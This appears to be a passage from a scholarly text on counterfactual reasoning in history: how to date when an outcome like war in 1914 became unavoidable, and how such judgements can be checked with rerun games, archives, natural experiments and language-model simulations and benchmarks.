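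The score can fail for a war. If the July crisis ran for 32 days, from the assassination to Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July, then Germany declared war on Russia only two days after it ended. The logarithm of 2/32 is about −2.8, which makes the score negative, and under Capoccia and Kelemen's rule a negative score means that the period was not a critical juncture. Hardly any historian would accept that about July 1914. Capoccia and Kelemen designed the formula for institutions that become entrenched over years, and they acknowledge that it fails when the outcome follows immediately. They offer it as an aid to thinking and don't expect historians to calculate scores. An analyst dating the outbreak of a war should keep the probability jump and ignore the time term.

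In their second case, Capoccia and Kelemen use the idea to question whether an obvious candidate was a critical juncture. Over several decades, a set of treaties between European states turned into something close to a federal constitution. In 1963 and 1964, the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts and that it overrides national law. The later system could not have developed without these two doctrines. But the court had a standing interest in extending its own power and a steady supply of cases, so if it had not announced the doctrines then, it might well have done so later. National judges and governments also took until 1979 to accept them everywhere, and sixteen years is too long to count as a brief moment of choice.

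They prefer an earlier and less dramatic candidate, Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which came into force in 1958. It let national courts refer questions of European law to the European court. A low-level German customs official suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. But it produced cases that built up the court's authority, gave national judges support in domestic disputes, and gave private litigants a new legal tool.

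The argument against 1963 has the same form as Bundy's remark about streetcars. A step can be necessary for an outcome without being the last chance to avoid it, if someone was bound to try again. The argument for Article 177 is less complete, as Capoccia and Kelemen partly admit by leaving a full study of its effects to others. A government could easily have struck the article out in the negotiations, so O was high, but governments could also have amended the treaty later or resisted the court's early rulings. Article 177 may therefore have made the outcome much more likely without closing off the alternatives.

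An outcome can also be contingent even if no one person could have avoided it. The economist W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Small accidents, such as a dog running into the road, give one side a slight lead, and soon everybody has to follow. No driver could have decided the result. Capoccia and Kelemen answer that real traffic rules usually had a more political origin. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried it across much of Europe. Unlike Arthur's island, Paris had an official behind the rule, so an analyst can examine what would have happened if that official had decided differently.

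### Critical events

A juncture may last for years, which makes it hard to use for dating when the alternatives closed. Capoccia and Kelemen note that the junctures in one well-known study of Latin America lasted between nine and twenty-three years. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney use a narrower concept, the critical event, which has a clear beginning and end, is contingent, and is causally important for the outcome in one particular case.

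In one approach, an event is contingent if it was not expected, given well-specified expectations, and its contingency is the share of possible cases in which it does not happen. Its causal importance depends on how close it comes to being necessary and to being sufficient for the outcome. To count as important, it must score well above 50% on at least one of these measures and well above 0% on both. The second threshold excludes trivial conditions, such as the oxygen that every war requires.

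Suppose an analyst imagines 100 runs of the same crisis, with these invented results:

| | Outcome follows | Outcome avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Event does not occur | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| All runs | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The event is missing from 80 of the 100 runs, so its contingency is 80%. It is 90% sufficient, because the outcome follows in 18 of the 20 runs that contain it. It is 43% necessary, because it is present in 18 of the 42 runs in which the outcome happens. It therefore qualifies as a critical event. The chance of avoiding the outcome is 58% before the event, drops to 10% if it occurs, and rises to 70% if it does not.

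The table does not establish that the alternatives closed on the day of the event, because the 10% is an average over whatever people happen to do afterwards, while A(t) depends on the best thing they could have done. Suppose the event is Hitler's appointment. In three of the twenty runs the president dismisses him within weeks, and in two of those three the dictatorship never forms. Dismissal then prevents the outcome two times in three, although the average chance of avoidance is still only 10%. If the president could really have dismissed him in the other seventeen runs, the outcome was still avoidable after the event, and the closing date is later. Similarly, the 70% is relevant to avoidability only if somebody could have prevented the event.

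Nobody can count the possible runs of history, so *Critical Event Analysis in Case Study Research* (García-Montoya and Mahoney, 2023) offers guidelines for judging contingency from theoretical expectations, and necessity and sufficiency from imagined cases. Its most practical device is the "closest possible inconsistent case." To test necessity, the analyst removes the event and looks for the smallest change to history that still produces the outcome. To test sufficiency, the analyst keeps the event and looks for the smallest change in the surrounding circumstances that prevents the outcome. The larger the change required, the more necessary or sufficient the event was.

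Lebow and Levy's disagreement about whether Germany would have found another pretext without the Sarajevo assassination concerns the first test, whether the assassination was necessary. The second test, whether it was sufficient, is easier. If the assassination had still happened but the kaiser had told Austria on 5 July that he would not support an attack on Serbia, the Austrians would probably not have gone ahead alone. Only one man would have had to change his mind. The assassination was therefore some way from being sufficient, and the alternatives must have closed later than 28 June even if Lebow is right that it was necessary.

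The thresholds are imprecise. In the earlier example of the border shooting, the rivalry between the two states was present in most possible worlds and was 100% necessary and 11% sufficient for war. If 11% counts as "substantially higher" than 0%, the rivalry is an important cause of the war but not a contingent one, even though the war is contingent. García-Montoya and Mahoney hold that this combination is logically impossible. To rule it out, they would have to set the second threshold higher than 11%, and they do not say where.

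Contingency also depends on whose expectations the analyst uses. An analyst who relies on a theory about alliances and railway timetables would be surprised by an attack on an Austrian archduke. A policeman in 1914 would have been less surprised, because assassins had killed an Austrian empress, an Italian king and an American president in the previous two decades. The choice affects whether the assassination counts as critical, but not the closing date, because how surprising the event was does not change the chance of avoiding war afterwards.

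### When no single date exists

Some outcomes have no critical event. García-Montoya and Mahoney name gradual change as the main rival to their own critical-event explanations. In gradual change, many small, unremarkable causes push in the same direction until they produce a result nobody expected. They advise testing any claim about a critical event against this rival explanation, and leave open which of the two is more common.

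A cumulative cause may pass a threshold and set off a rapid change, often called a tipping point. Capoccia and Kelemen do not count this as a critical juncture, because the probability of the outcome had been rising steadily and choices on the eve of the change mattered no more than earlier ones. They grant that someone acting just before the change might have held it off. Whether that would have counted as avoiding the outcome depends on L, because if the cumulative cause continued, acting then would probably only have delayed the outcome.

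Analysts can date a sudden loss of alternatives much more confidently than a gradual one. Suppose the best available step starts with a 90% chance of lasting success, and this falls by five percentage points a year. It reaches 50% after eight years. If the analyst's estimates are all ten points too low, the real date is year ten, and if they are all ten points too high, it is year six. Nobody could detect an error of that size from documents. In the 100 runs above, if somebody could have prevented the event and nobody could do anything useful afterwards, the chance drops from 70% to 10% in a day, and a ten-point error does not change the date.

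A mixed pattern is also possible. Dunning summarises the political scientist Paul Pierson's view that no particular result is very likely when a juncture begins, but increasing returns then make the outcome more and more determined. Increasing returns means that each step along a path makes the next step on it more attractive, as with the drivers on Arthur's island. Under this pattern the first few choices matter most, but turning back may just get harder over time, with no moment at which it goes from feasible to hopeless. An analyst who finds this pattern should report the years over which the chance of avoidance fell rather than a single year.

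### Inevitability and impossibility curves

Both approaches described so far need probabilities, and in practice these come from experts who already know the outcome. Their judgements are subject to hindsight bias, and tracing the path that led to the real outcome makes the other paths harder to see. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who have learned an outcome find it hard to recall that they were once unsure of it. Lebow reports that specialists in his own field thought peace between Egypt and Israel and a peaceful end to the Cold War were improbable, but afterwards many described both as all but inevitable.

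One proposed cure for hindsight bias uses a second bias to counter it. People tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they have pictured vividly. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues gave some participants scenarios of what might happen to patients after psychotherapy. Those participants judged the events more likely than a control group did, even when the researchers told everyone that the scenarios were hypothetical. Lebow and Tetlock reasoned that imagining alternatives vividly might similarly help historians remember how uncertain they once were about the outcome.

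Tetlock and Lebow (2001) tested this in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, mainly by using two curves. For each day of the Cuban missile crisis from 16 to 29 October 1962, an expert estimated the probability of some form of peaceful ending. These estimates form an inevitability curve, which reaches 100% when the crisis ends. The expert could also estimate, for the same days, the combined probability of all the more violent endings. These estimates form an impossibility curve, which falls to zero. The first curve shows the day on which peace became certain, and the second shows the day on which every more violent ending became impossible.

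Logically, the two curves contain the same information, because the crisis had to end either peacefully or violently. On any day the two probabilities should therefore add up to 1, and the two dates should coincide. If the sum is above 1, at least one of the estimates is too high.

In the first experiment, with 76 experts, one group's probability of peace and another group's probability of war summed to 1.19. The people who thought about how war might have come rated it more likely than the other group's estimate of peace allowed. When the same person gave both probabilities, the sum was 1.04. This near-consistency is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because someone who has just put peace at 80% can write 20% for war without thinking about it.

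The second experiment, with 64 experts, added unpacking, in which the expert splits a broad class of outcomes into specific ones and judges each separately. A violent ending to the missile crisis could be a skirmish that stayed in the Caribbean, a conventional war that spread beyond it, or an exchange of nuclear weapons. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had already found that people usually give the pieces a higher total probability than the whole, because a detailed description brings to mind possibilities that a general one leaves out. Among experts with a low need for closure (those comfortable without a definite answer), unpacking brought the combined probability of peace and war to 1.38, as when an expert judges peace 80% likely and war 58% likely on the same day.

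For the third experiment Tetlock and Lebow went to 63 world historians and a much larger subject, the rise of the West to global dominance. Here the sum reached 1.41, and the dates separated as well:

| | Western dominance became inevitable | All alternatives became impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Without unpacking | 1731 | 1749 |
| After unpacking | 1751 | 1787 |

The two questions gave dates 18 years apart without unpacking and 36 years apart with it. Unpacking also moved the first question's date 20 years later and the second's 38 years later. A historian could have got an early date, 1731, by asking the first question without unpacking, or a late one, 1787, by asking the second after a discussion of alternatives, without misreporting anything in either case. The years are group averages, so they look far more exact than any historian's opinion about the eighteenth century is likely to be.

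The results for the missile crisis were less favourable to the theory. The probabilities from the two questions differed significantly, but the dates did not. This may be because the crisis lasted only two weeks and ended with a well-known exchange of messages, which leaves little room to disagree about when it was over. Inconsistent probabilities therefore need not produce inconsistent dates.

Tetlock and Lebow also varied how much the experts read about alternatives. In his preview of the work, Lebow described three groups. One judged how inevitable the course of the crisis was, another first read about three points at which it might have gone differently, and a third also read arguments for why each alternative was plausible. He wrote that judgements of contingency varied in proportion to how fully the alternatives were unpacked, but the 2001 article found no difference between moderate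 and heavy exposure. This suggests that a few concrete alternatives are enough to shift people's judgements and that more argument adds nothing measurable. However, the samples were small and split among several conditions, so the study could easily have missed a modest extra effect.

The participants were also volunteers, and specialists who don't take counterfactuals seriously had little reason to take part. The averages may therefore reflect people who are more willing than most of their colleagues to imagine alternatives. This matters for the size of the effects but less for the inconsistency itself, because a willingness to imagine alternatives doesn't justify probabilities that add up to 1.38.

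These experiments cannot show which curve is closer to the truth. Hindsight may make the inevitability curve too high, vivid imagination may make the impossibility curve too high, or both curves may be wrong. Lebow treats the extra contingency as a gain because people recover an uncertainty they had lost. That is persuasive until the probabilities of the real outcome and its alternatives sum to more than 1. Beyond that point, the experts judge the alternatives more likely while believing in the real outcome about as firmly as before, so they have not recovered uncertainty about it.

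The curves measure how likely Western dominance was in a given year, which is slightly different from whether anyone could have acted that year to prevent it. It is hard to name a ruler, in Europe or anywhere else, who could have done so in 1731.

### Three defences against an unwelcome alternative

Experts with a strong need for closure were less likely to contradict themselves but more likely to reject alternatives that threatened a theory they believed in. Tetlock and Lebow describe three defences against such alternatives. For example, an expert who thinks nuclear deterrence made the superpowers too cautious to fight might hear that the missile crisis nearly ended in nuclear war because Kennedy might have ordered an air strike.

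The expert can deny the antecedent by arguing that Kennedy would never have ordered the air strike. Or the expert can accept the strike but deny the link, arguing that Khrushchev would not have retaliated. If both replies fail, the expert can use a redirecting counterfactual and argue that fighting would have started, but that both leaders would have been so frightened that they stopped it within days. These replies correspond closely to O, P and L, the three parts of the test for avoidability.

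For that reason, the defences are legitimate in themselves. Levy used the third when he argued, with evidence about German planning, that a peaceful summer in 1914 would only have postponed the war. But a scholar applies a double standard by requiring unwelcome alternatives to pass all three tests and welcome ones to pass none. *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) reports this double standard across two studies. In the first, experts on world politics rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims undermined their preferred explanation of the past. In the second, experts whose forecasts had failed welcomed such claims. Someone who had predicted that the Communist Party would keep control of the Soviet Union could point out, for example, that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Both tendencies were stronger in people with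 a high need for closure and simplicity.

Lebow describes a survey of international relations specialists in which those with the most faith in general theories were also the most dismissive of plausible counterfactuals and the quickest to argue that history would have returned to its original course. The closing date can therefore depend on which expert is asked, as well as on which question. A committed theorist will tend to date the closing early if the theory makes the outcome look natural, while a colleague who enjoys complexity may date it long after the alternatives had become hopeless.

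Tetlock and Lebow recommend that the analyst alternate between the two framings, asking why the real outcome happened and then how each alternative might have happened, until the answers are consistent. This makes theorists spend time on the alternatives and makes the other experts notice that their probabilities no longer sum to one.

### Dating July 1914 with both questions

The remedy can be used to date when an outcome became unavoidable. For each date, the analyst identifies the best step still open. The analyst then asks one group how likely the outcome was even if somebody had taken that step, and asks a second group how likely avoidance was if somebody had taken it. The example below uses invented figures, and the outcome is a general European war before the end of 1914. This cutoff leaves aside the dispute over what would have happened by 1917.

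| Date | Best remaining step | War anyway | No war | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June | Officials end the archduke's visit | 10% | 95% | 1.05 |
| 5 July | Germany refuses to support an attack on Serbia | 25% | 85% | 1.10 |
| 23 July | Austria sends Serbia milder demands | 40% | 75% | 1.15 |
| 28 July | Austria agrees to stop at Belgrade | 55% | 65% | 1.20 |
| 30 July | Russia refrains from general mobilisation | 70% | 45% | 1.15 |

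The first group judged that war became more likely than not on 28 July whatever anyone did, so its last open date in the table is 23 July. The second group judged that avoidance was still more likely than not on 28 July and had fallen below one half only by 30 July. The alternatives therefore closed after 23 July or after 28 July, depending on which group's estimates are used. The two groups' probabilities add up to as much as 1.20.

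The analyst could get a single date by dividing each pair of figures by its sum. On 28 July this turns 65% into 54%, which leaves the war still avoidable that day. But this method works only if both groups exaggerated in the same proportion, and nothing in the experiments supports that. A better way to narrow the range is to find out why the groups disagree about 28 July. If the first group assumed that Austria would ignore a German request to stop at Belgrade, and the second that Austria would obey, documents from Vienna may show which assumption was right.

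Each step also has to pass the test for O before it enters the table, and the list should continue past the first date when the alternatives seem to have closed. Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening, and approved it again the next day. An analyst who stopped at the first order would have missed several hours in which Russia had actually refused general mobilisation.

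The working rule is to ask both questions, of separate groups where possible, and to report the range of dates along with the sum of the estimates. A sum close to 1 from separate groups suggests that the wording of the questions had little effect on the date. If the sum is 1.4, researchers should investigate the estimates before basing an argument on the date.

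## Checking counterfactual judgements where the truth can be known

Two groups of experts could give probabilities for 28 July 1914 that add up to 1, and both could still be badly wrong. Testing the accuracy of such judgements requires cases where the answer is known, and nobody can rerun that summer with a different instruction from Berlin. Researchers have instead used games they can rerun, documents that archives release later, and events that luck decided. Some now also use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to act out altered histories.

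### Games that can be rerun

After an intelligence failure, the review often concludes that a different method would have avoided it. IARPA's *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) points out that such conclusions are counterfactual forecasts, that they often become standard practice, and that hardly anyone had measured how often they were right. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, wanted step-by-step methods for answering counterfactual questions and wanted to test them.

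IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. Researchers can run a simulation once as the "real" history, then change one thing and run it again, so they can score predictions about the altered history against the outcome of the second run. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* illustrates one team's work with the question of what would have happened if Hitler had been born a girl, but the team checked its accuracy on simulated games, according to the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who helped form it.

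Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) describe one such competition in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*. They credit IARPA without naming FOCUS, but their contract number is two away from the one in Charles River Analytics' *The "What If" Continuum*, which describes another FOCUS team's $4.5 million project. Participants spent an hour learning one of five simulations (the board game Stratego, the card game Hanabi, the traffic simulator ABStreets, CritterWorld or Pathwayz) and another three hours learning a procedure called IMPACT. Teams of three then worked for twelve hours over six days and answered eighteen questions, six about each of three counterfactual scenarios.

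Participants worked much as a careful historian would. They studied the background, looked for comparable cases, and drew a causal model with at least five factors, noting the direction and size of each factor's effect. They then assigned a probability to each possible outcome, discussed their disagreements with teammates, and revised their forecasts.

Widmer and colleagues compared ways of combining the three members' forecasts. Negative numbers in the table mean a smaller error than equal weighting gave.

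| Method of combining forecasts | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Include each member's earlier forecasts as well as the final one | −0.0066 |
| More weight for members who followed the procedure closely | −0.0052 |
| More weight for members who were sure of themselves | −0.0009 |
| More weight for members who were accurate about factual outcomes | +0.0019 |
| More weight for members in whom teammates had confidence | +0.0034 |

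Accuracy about what really happened did not help identify who was good at judging alternatives. This would matter a great deal for history, where a scholar's authority rests mostly on knowledge of real events. But the differences are tiny, and Widmer and colleagues do not report the error under equal weighting, so the teams could have been very accurate or hardly better than chance.

Few accuracy figures from FOCUS seem to have been published. IARPA claims that the programme helped analysts correctly judge how history would have differed if someone had acted differently on a given date, but gives no numbers. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) write only one sentence about research in simulated worlds, reporting that it reinforced an earlier finding that the best forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely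 happen about 70% of the time. That is encouraging, but it concerns the best forecasters, and most historians have never had their forecasts scored.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) give more detailed figures for language models. They used Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, collect taxes and fight. They copied a saved game at turn 60, changed one thing in the copy and let the game continue. In some copies a civilisation became a republic, and in others it received 500 gold. The models read a report on the game up to turn 60 and forecast later events, such as whether a civilisation's treasury would exceed a certain amount.

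They scored these forecasts with the Brier score, which is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster averages 0, and someone who always answers 50% averages 0.25.

When Lee and colleagues told the models about the change, all nine models' forecasts moved closer on average to what happened in the altered game. The average gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, scored 0.169 with no "if" in the question and 0.165 with an "if" that changed nothing, but a much worse 0.360 when the "if" was the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responded to the change itself and not to the wording. They are probably right, but answering 50% every time would have scored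 better than 0.360.

Scores based on a single rerun also depend heavily on luck. Suppose an event happens in 60% of reruns of an altered game. Over many reruns, a forecaster who says 60% gets an average score of 0.24, and one who says 90% gets 0.33, where lower is better. But if the researcher runs the game only once, the overconfident forecaster has a 60% chance of getting the better score. Lee and colleagues suggest running each starting position many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against the resulting frequency. This would be ideal for studying avoidability, since the analyst could take an action in the game and count how often it prevented the outcome.

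The main doubt is whether skill at judging games carries over to history. Freeciv has fixed rules, and simple programs play its civilisations, so nothing in it corresponds to a chancellor who needs the socialists' support. There is some evidence that skill at ordinary forecasts carries over. Across 30 models, rankings on Freeciv and on real-world questions had a correlation of 0.43, or 0.63 for the shortest forecasts (identical rankings would give 1). Nobody can make the same comparison for counterfactual forecasts, because we can't know what would have happened in real history. The closest substitute would be to test whether people who judge alternatives well in one game also do so in a very different one.

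### Documents that nobody has read yet

Some of the guesses behind a counterfactual concern real events, and later evidence can prove them right or wrong. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose a practice they call retrodiction, in which historians write down what they expect unopened archives to contain and how confident they are, then score themselves when the files are released. Britain's National Archives, for example, withholds many government documents for twenty years, and scholars often know which files exist but not what they contain.

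They also propose tournaments in which the organisers have seen newly released documents but the participants have not. They report no results from such a tournament and warn against expecting high accuracy. Social scientists who forecast trends such as depression and political polarisation in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic did no better than a sample of ordinary Americans.

Retrodiction is about what did happen, so Gill and colleagues distinguish it from counterfactual reasoning. It can still test estimates of O(a), the chance that somebody could have taken a step. A historian in 1986 might have given a 30% probability that Kennedy had secretly prepared a way to accept a public trade over the Turkish missiles. The next year, a letter appeared in which Dean Rusk said that Kennedy had done so. If Rusk told the truth, the historian's Brier score is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. With a few dozen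 such scores, readers would know how far to trust the historian's judgement of which options were open. They would learn much less about the historian's judgement of how Khrushchev would have responded to an offer that Kennedy never made.

### Assassinations that failed

Luck sometimes creates a natural experiment in real history. Jones and Olken used one when they compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. They collected 298 attempts from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. After an attempt on an autocrat, they found that a transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely if the autocrat died. They also found some effect on the intensity of small conflicts.

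Comparing countries whose autocrats died with countries whose autocrats survived answers a counterfactual question about autocrats in general. Each country has two possible results, one if the leader dies and one if the leader lives, and we can observe only one of them. The countries whose leaders survived let us estimate what would have happened in the others had their leaders lived, but only as an average for the whole group.

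The same 13-point gap can come from different effects in individual countries, so it leaves much open about any one of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that democracy follows 20 of every 100 killings and 7 of every 100 failed attempts. Then about 7 of the 100 countries where the autocrat died would have become democracies anyway. If all 7 are among the 20 that did, the killings produced 13 democracies and prevented none. If none of the 7 are, the killings produced all 20 and prevented 7 others.

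So between 65% and 100% of the democracies that followed a killing would owe their existence to it. A historian who knew nothing else about one of these countries could start from that range, but historians usually know more. If, for example, the autocrat was already negotiating with the opposition, the country is not typical of the group, and the historian has to turn to documents and process tracing.

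The comparison also fits some questions about assassination better than others. It is between successful and failed attempts, and a failed attempt differs from no attempt because a leader who survives may respond with repression. It suits Reagan's shooting in 1981 quite well, but Franz Ferdinand's assassination less well. He was heir to the throne, not a national leader, and the outcome in question was a European war, not a change in how Austria-Hungary was governed.

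### A simulated Kennedy

Political scientists were using computer simulations to rerun history long before language models existed. A 1996 collection edited by Tetlock and Belkin includes a chapter on this by Lars-Erik Cederman. In 2023, a system called WarAgent used language models to play the governments in both world wars, so the researchers did not have to write a rule for every decision.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From Script to Stage*, simulated thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis. Language models first wrote and selected a script with 29 factors, including each side's nuclear strength and each leader's hostility. Other models then played the United States and the Soviet Union. In the run meant to reproduce history, the crisis ended peacefully and relations stayed tense. Guo and colleagues then forced the simulated Kennedy to take a hard line throughout. Small clashes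 broke out between 23 and 24 October, and the simulation ended in a limited conflict.

The simulation adds little support for the plausible claim that a harder line would have led to fighting. Guo and colleagues started from the request "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis" and kept adjusting their input in response to the results. Their method also includes a supervising program that checks for departures from the storyline and introduces a "correction event" when it finds one. The date of the clashes is also suspect, because the script had scheduled an event for 23–24 October and the estimated probability of war rose on those days in the historical run too.

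The researchers measured realism by how closely the simulated decisions resembled the real ones in meaning. With one program, the similarity was 53.5 for the historical run and 50.9 for the run with the hard-line Kennedy. With another, it was 72.5 and 66.3. Because these scores barely distinguish the historical run from the counterfactual one, they are weak evidence of how realistic either run was.

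Even with a better measure, the basic problem would remain that these models were trained on text full of accounts of how the missile crisis ended. Suppose a simulation that captured the two governments' behaviour would end peacefully 90% of the time, and one that only repeated the history books would do so 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a peaceful ending multiplies the odds that the simulation is of the first kind by 0.90/0.95, which is slightly less than 1. Matching history is therefore no evidence that the simulation is accurate, and there is no historical record against which to check the altered run.

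Researchers have tried to remove specific material from trained models. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which two researchers largely erased Harry Potter from a small model with about an hour's computing. Later tests found no such method that made a model behave as if it had never been trained on the material. Removing the missile crisis would be harder still, because it has influenced half a century of writing about presidents, nuclear weapons and Cuba.

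Another approach is to train a model only on old text. Wilkens describes one built from English writing published before 1931, although keeping later material out has proved difficult. If later material were kept out, such a model could predict the outcomes of crises in the later 1930s without training on accounts of them, and a match with the record would be real evidence. The model would be no use for testing judgements about July 1914, because its training text would include sixteen years of argument about that crisis. For recent events, FutureSearch gives models a collection of web pages saved before each question had an answer. That stops a model from looking up the result, but the event also has to be more recent than the model's training text.

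Models may also infer what an experiment is testing. Wilkens cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which two language models did so in 53% of cases. When Zhou and colleagues enforced six conditions for a valid simulation, many effects that others had reported did not appear. One condition is that the instructions must not settle the outcome in advance. A program that steers the run back to its storyline comes close to violating this condition.

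### Grading the reasoning instead of the answer

When the true answer cannot be known, researchers can still examine the argument. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) put 220 "what if" questions to six language models. They selected the questions from 611 candidates on public sites, including Quora and an alternative history forum. The questions cover science and technology (113), history and society (79), or both (28). One example is what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread.

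Each answer received two marks, and the final score is their average. For the first, another model (GPT-5.4) broke the answer into claims, drew the causal links between them and calculated the percentage of links that the text supported. For the second, GPT-5.4 graded the answer against criteria written for that question, such as whether it kept to the premise, covered the main mechanisms and expressed uncertainty.

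| Model | Final score | Links supported, science | Links supported, history and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 57.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 69.1 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 68.4 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.1 | 64.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3 Max | 52.3 | 64.9 | 49.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 52.0 | 57.7 | 49.6 |

Every model did worse on history and society than on science, on both measures. The judge came from the same company as the top-scoring model, which is a reason for some caution about the first-place result. The judge's final scores correlated fairly well with those of human graders, at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders.

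Wang and colleagues then examined the weak answers, those scoring below 60. The most common fault in every model was a causal gap, where the answer jumps to a consequence without the steps that would produce it. Between 49% and 70% of the weak answers had one. The models also drifted from the premise, for example by falling back on real-world facts. This happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 30% to 39% of the other models'. Historians make both mistakes too. A causal gap is a missing connecting assumption, and drifting from the premise often breaks cotenability, as when John Mueller used the missile crisis as evidence about a world without nuclear weapons.

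These scores do not measure truth, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An essay in which British neutrality in 1914 leads to an early European Union could support every link in the text and get full marks on the first test, even if Germany would never have behaved as the essay describes. Answers also get a higher second mark for tracing more mechanisms and consequences, even though longer chains are less probable.

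Scoblic and colleagues accept a similar limit in their work on relations between the United States and China. Because they had no "gold standard" for counterfactuals, they asked how much a change in the past should alter what experts believe now. They worked out the beliefs of four schools of thought from interviews and publications, and put numbers on them. From the beliefs of the school most worried about China, they estimated a 39% chance of Chinese military aggression within ten years. The estimate fell only to 32% when they assumed that Taiwan had spent more on preparing its defences. This suggests that Taiwan's past spending matters less to that school's forecast than its members' arguments imply, although the members did not supply the numbers and the result does not show what China would have done.

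### What each check can support

| Check | What it can support |
|---|---|
| Forecasts about games that researchers rerun | The accuracy of a forecaster or method, in worlds like the game |
| Predictions about unopened documents | A historian's judgement of what leaders knew, wanted and considered |
| Assassination attempts that luck decided | The average effect of a leader's death |
| Histories acted out by language models, and graded answers | The consistency of a story |

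An analyst of July 1914 could use all of these for different purposes. A language model is useful for finding missing steps or an overlooked reaction in Vienna, because the analyst can check each suggestion against documents and theory. The probabilities should come not from the model but from people or methods with a good record in games and archives, starting from an average effect where one exists.

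L(a), the chance that nothing later brings the outcome back, is the hardest part to check. In Freeciv, the nine models' average Brier score on ordinary forecasts rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than always answering 50%. Natural experiments are better for checking L(a) because researchers can wait to see what happens. If Jones and Olken look at a country ten years after an assassination attempt, their data already include any return to dictatorship in the meantime.

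## Using the method before the outcome is known

After American investigators arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, the agency asked a team of experts how it might have caught him sooner. According to Lebow, the team imagined security procedures and worked out which would have exposed him, using what it knew about his personality and the methods of his Soviet handlers. The answer is mainly useful for catching the next spy, who will have different habits, so a procedure that would almost certainly have caught Ames may have only a modest chance of catching anyone else.

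Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers would fail when the date changed. New York City officials were confident that widespread failures would not happen, but they tested how well the city's agencies would respond if they did. Lebow reports that the officials treated these scenarios as "future counterfactuals". The drill could show whether the planned response worked, though not how likely the failures were. Nobody can now run such a test on a proposal that Vienna turned down in 1914.

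An analyst can take the same five steps for an outcome that lies ahead, but each of them changes.

| Step | Outcome in the past | Outcome in the future |
|---|---|---|
| State the question | One outcome that happened | A class of outcomes, with a rule for deciding whether one of them has happened |
| Choose the change | The smallest rewrite of the real past | The smallest realistic departure from a stated default path |
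| Check the consequences | Follow the altered history and compare it with the record | Follow both paths, since neither has happened |
| Test with evidence | Archives and testimony | Indicators written down in advance |
| Date the closing | The last day on which a step would have worked | The last day on which somebody could begin a step that works |

Some of the scholars who worked on historical counterfactuals also developed this forward version. Steven Weber, who wanted counterfactuals to change how people think, wrote the chapter "Counterfactuals, Past and Future" in Tetlock and Belkin's collection. In 2000 Weber, Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Bernstein published "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems". According to Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues in *International studies in an unpredictable world*, that article argued that researchers who predict from general laws should also think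 through concrete scenarios. The same four scholars gave their reason in *Social Science as Case-Based Diagnostics* (2007), which argued that fifty years of well-funded theory had produced few useful results and that even the safest generalisations about war, such as that neighbours are more likely to fight, were close to trivial.

*Comparing Political Futures*, a critical study of scenario planning, traces the method to Herman Kahn's work at the RAND Corporation early in the Cold War and to the oil company Shell, which used it in the 1970s and 1980s.

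### Stating the outcome and the default path

In February 1997 a group of scholars that included Stein, Lebow and Weber began to work out how relations between Israel and the Palestinians might look in 2002. *Five scenarios of the Israel‐Palestinian relationship in 2002* (Stein, Barnett and colleagues, 1998) defined the possible outcomes by whether there would be significant violence, whether the two sides would negotiate an agreement, whether the Palestinians would hold more territory than in 1997, and whether they would have an independent state or only autonomy. These four questions, with two answers each, gave 16 outcomes, of which the group kept five. It dropped the eight without violence, because no member thought that any outcome could come about peacefully, and three others that it considered very unlikely. For example, no Palestinian leader would have negotiated a state confined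 to the territory of 1997.

The group was right about the violence, but the rest of its forecast is hard to score. Agreements in 1998 and 1999 gave the Palestinians somewhat more of the West Bank. Then an uprising began, and in the spring of 2002 Israeli troops re-entered most of the West Bank's main cities. Because the group counted interim agreements as negotiated ones, a reader could score the outcome either as an agreement with more territory or as continued deadlock. A historian can refine the definition of an outcome after reading the documents, but a forecaster has to decide beforehand which date counts and how to treat borderline cases. Otherwise it may be impossible to say whether the forecast was right.

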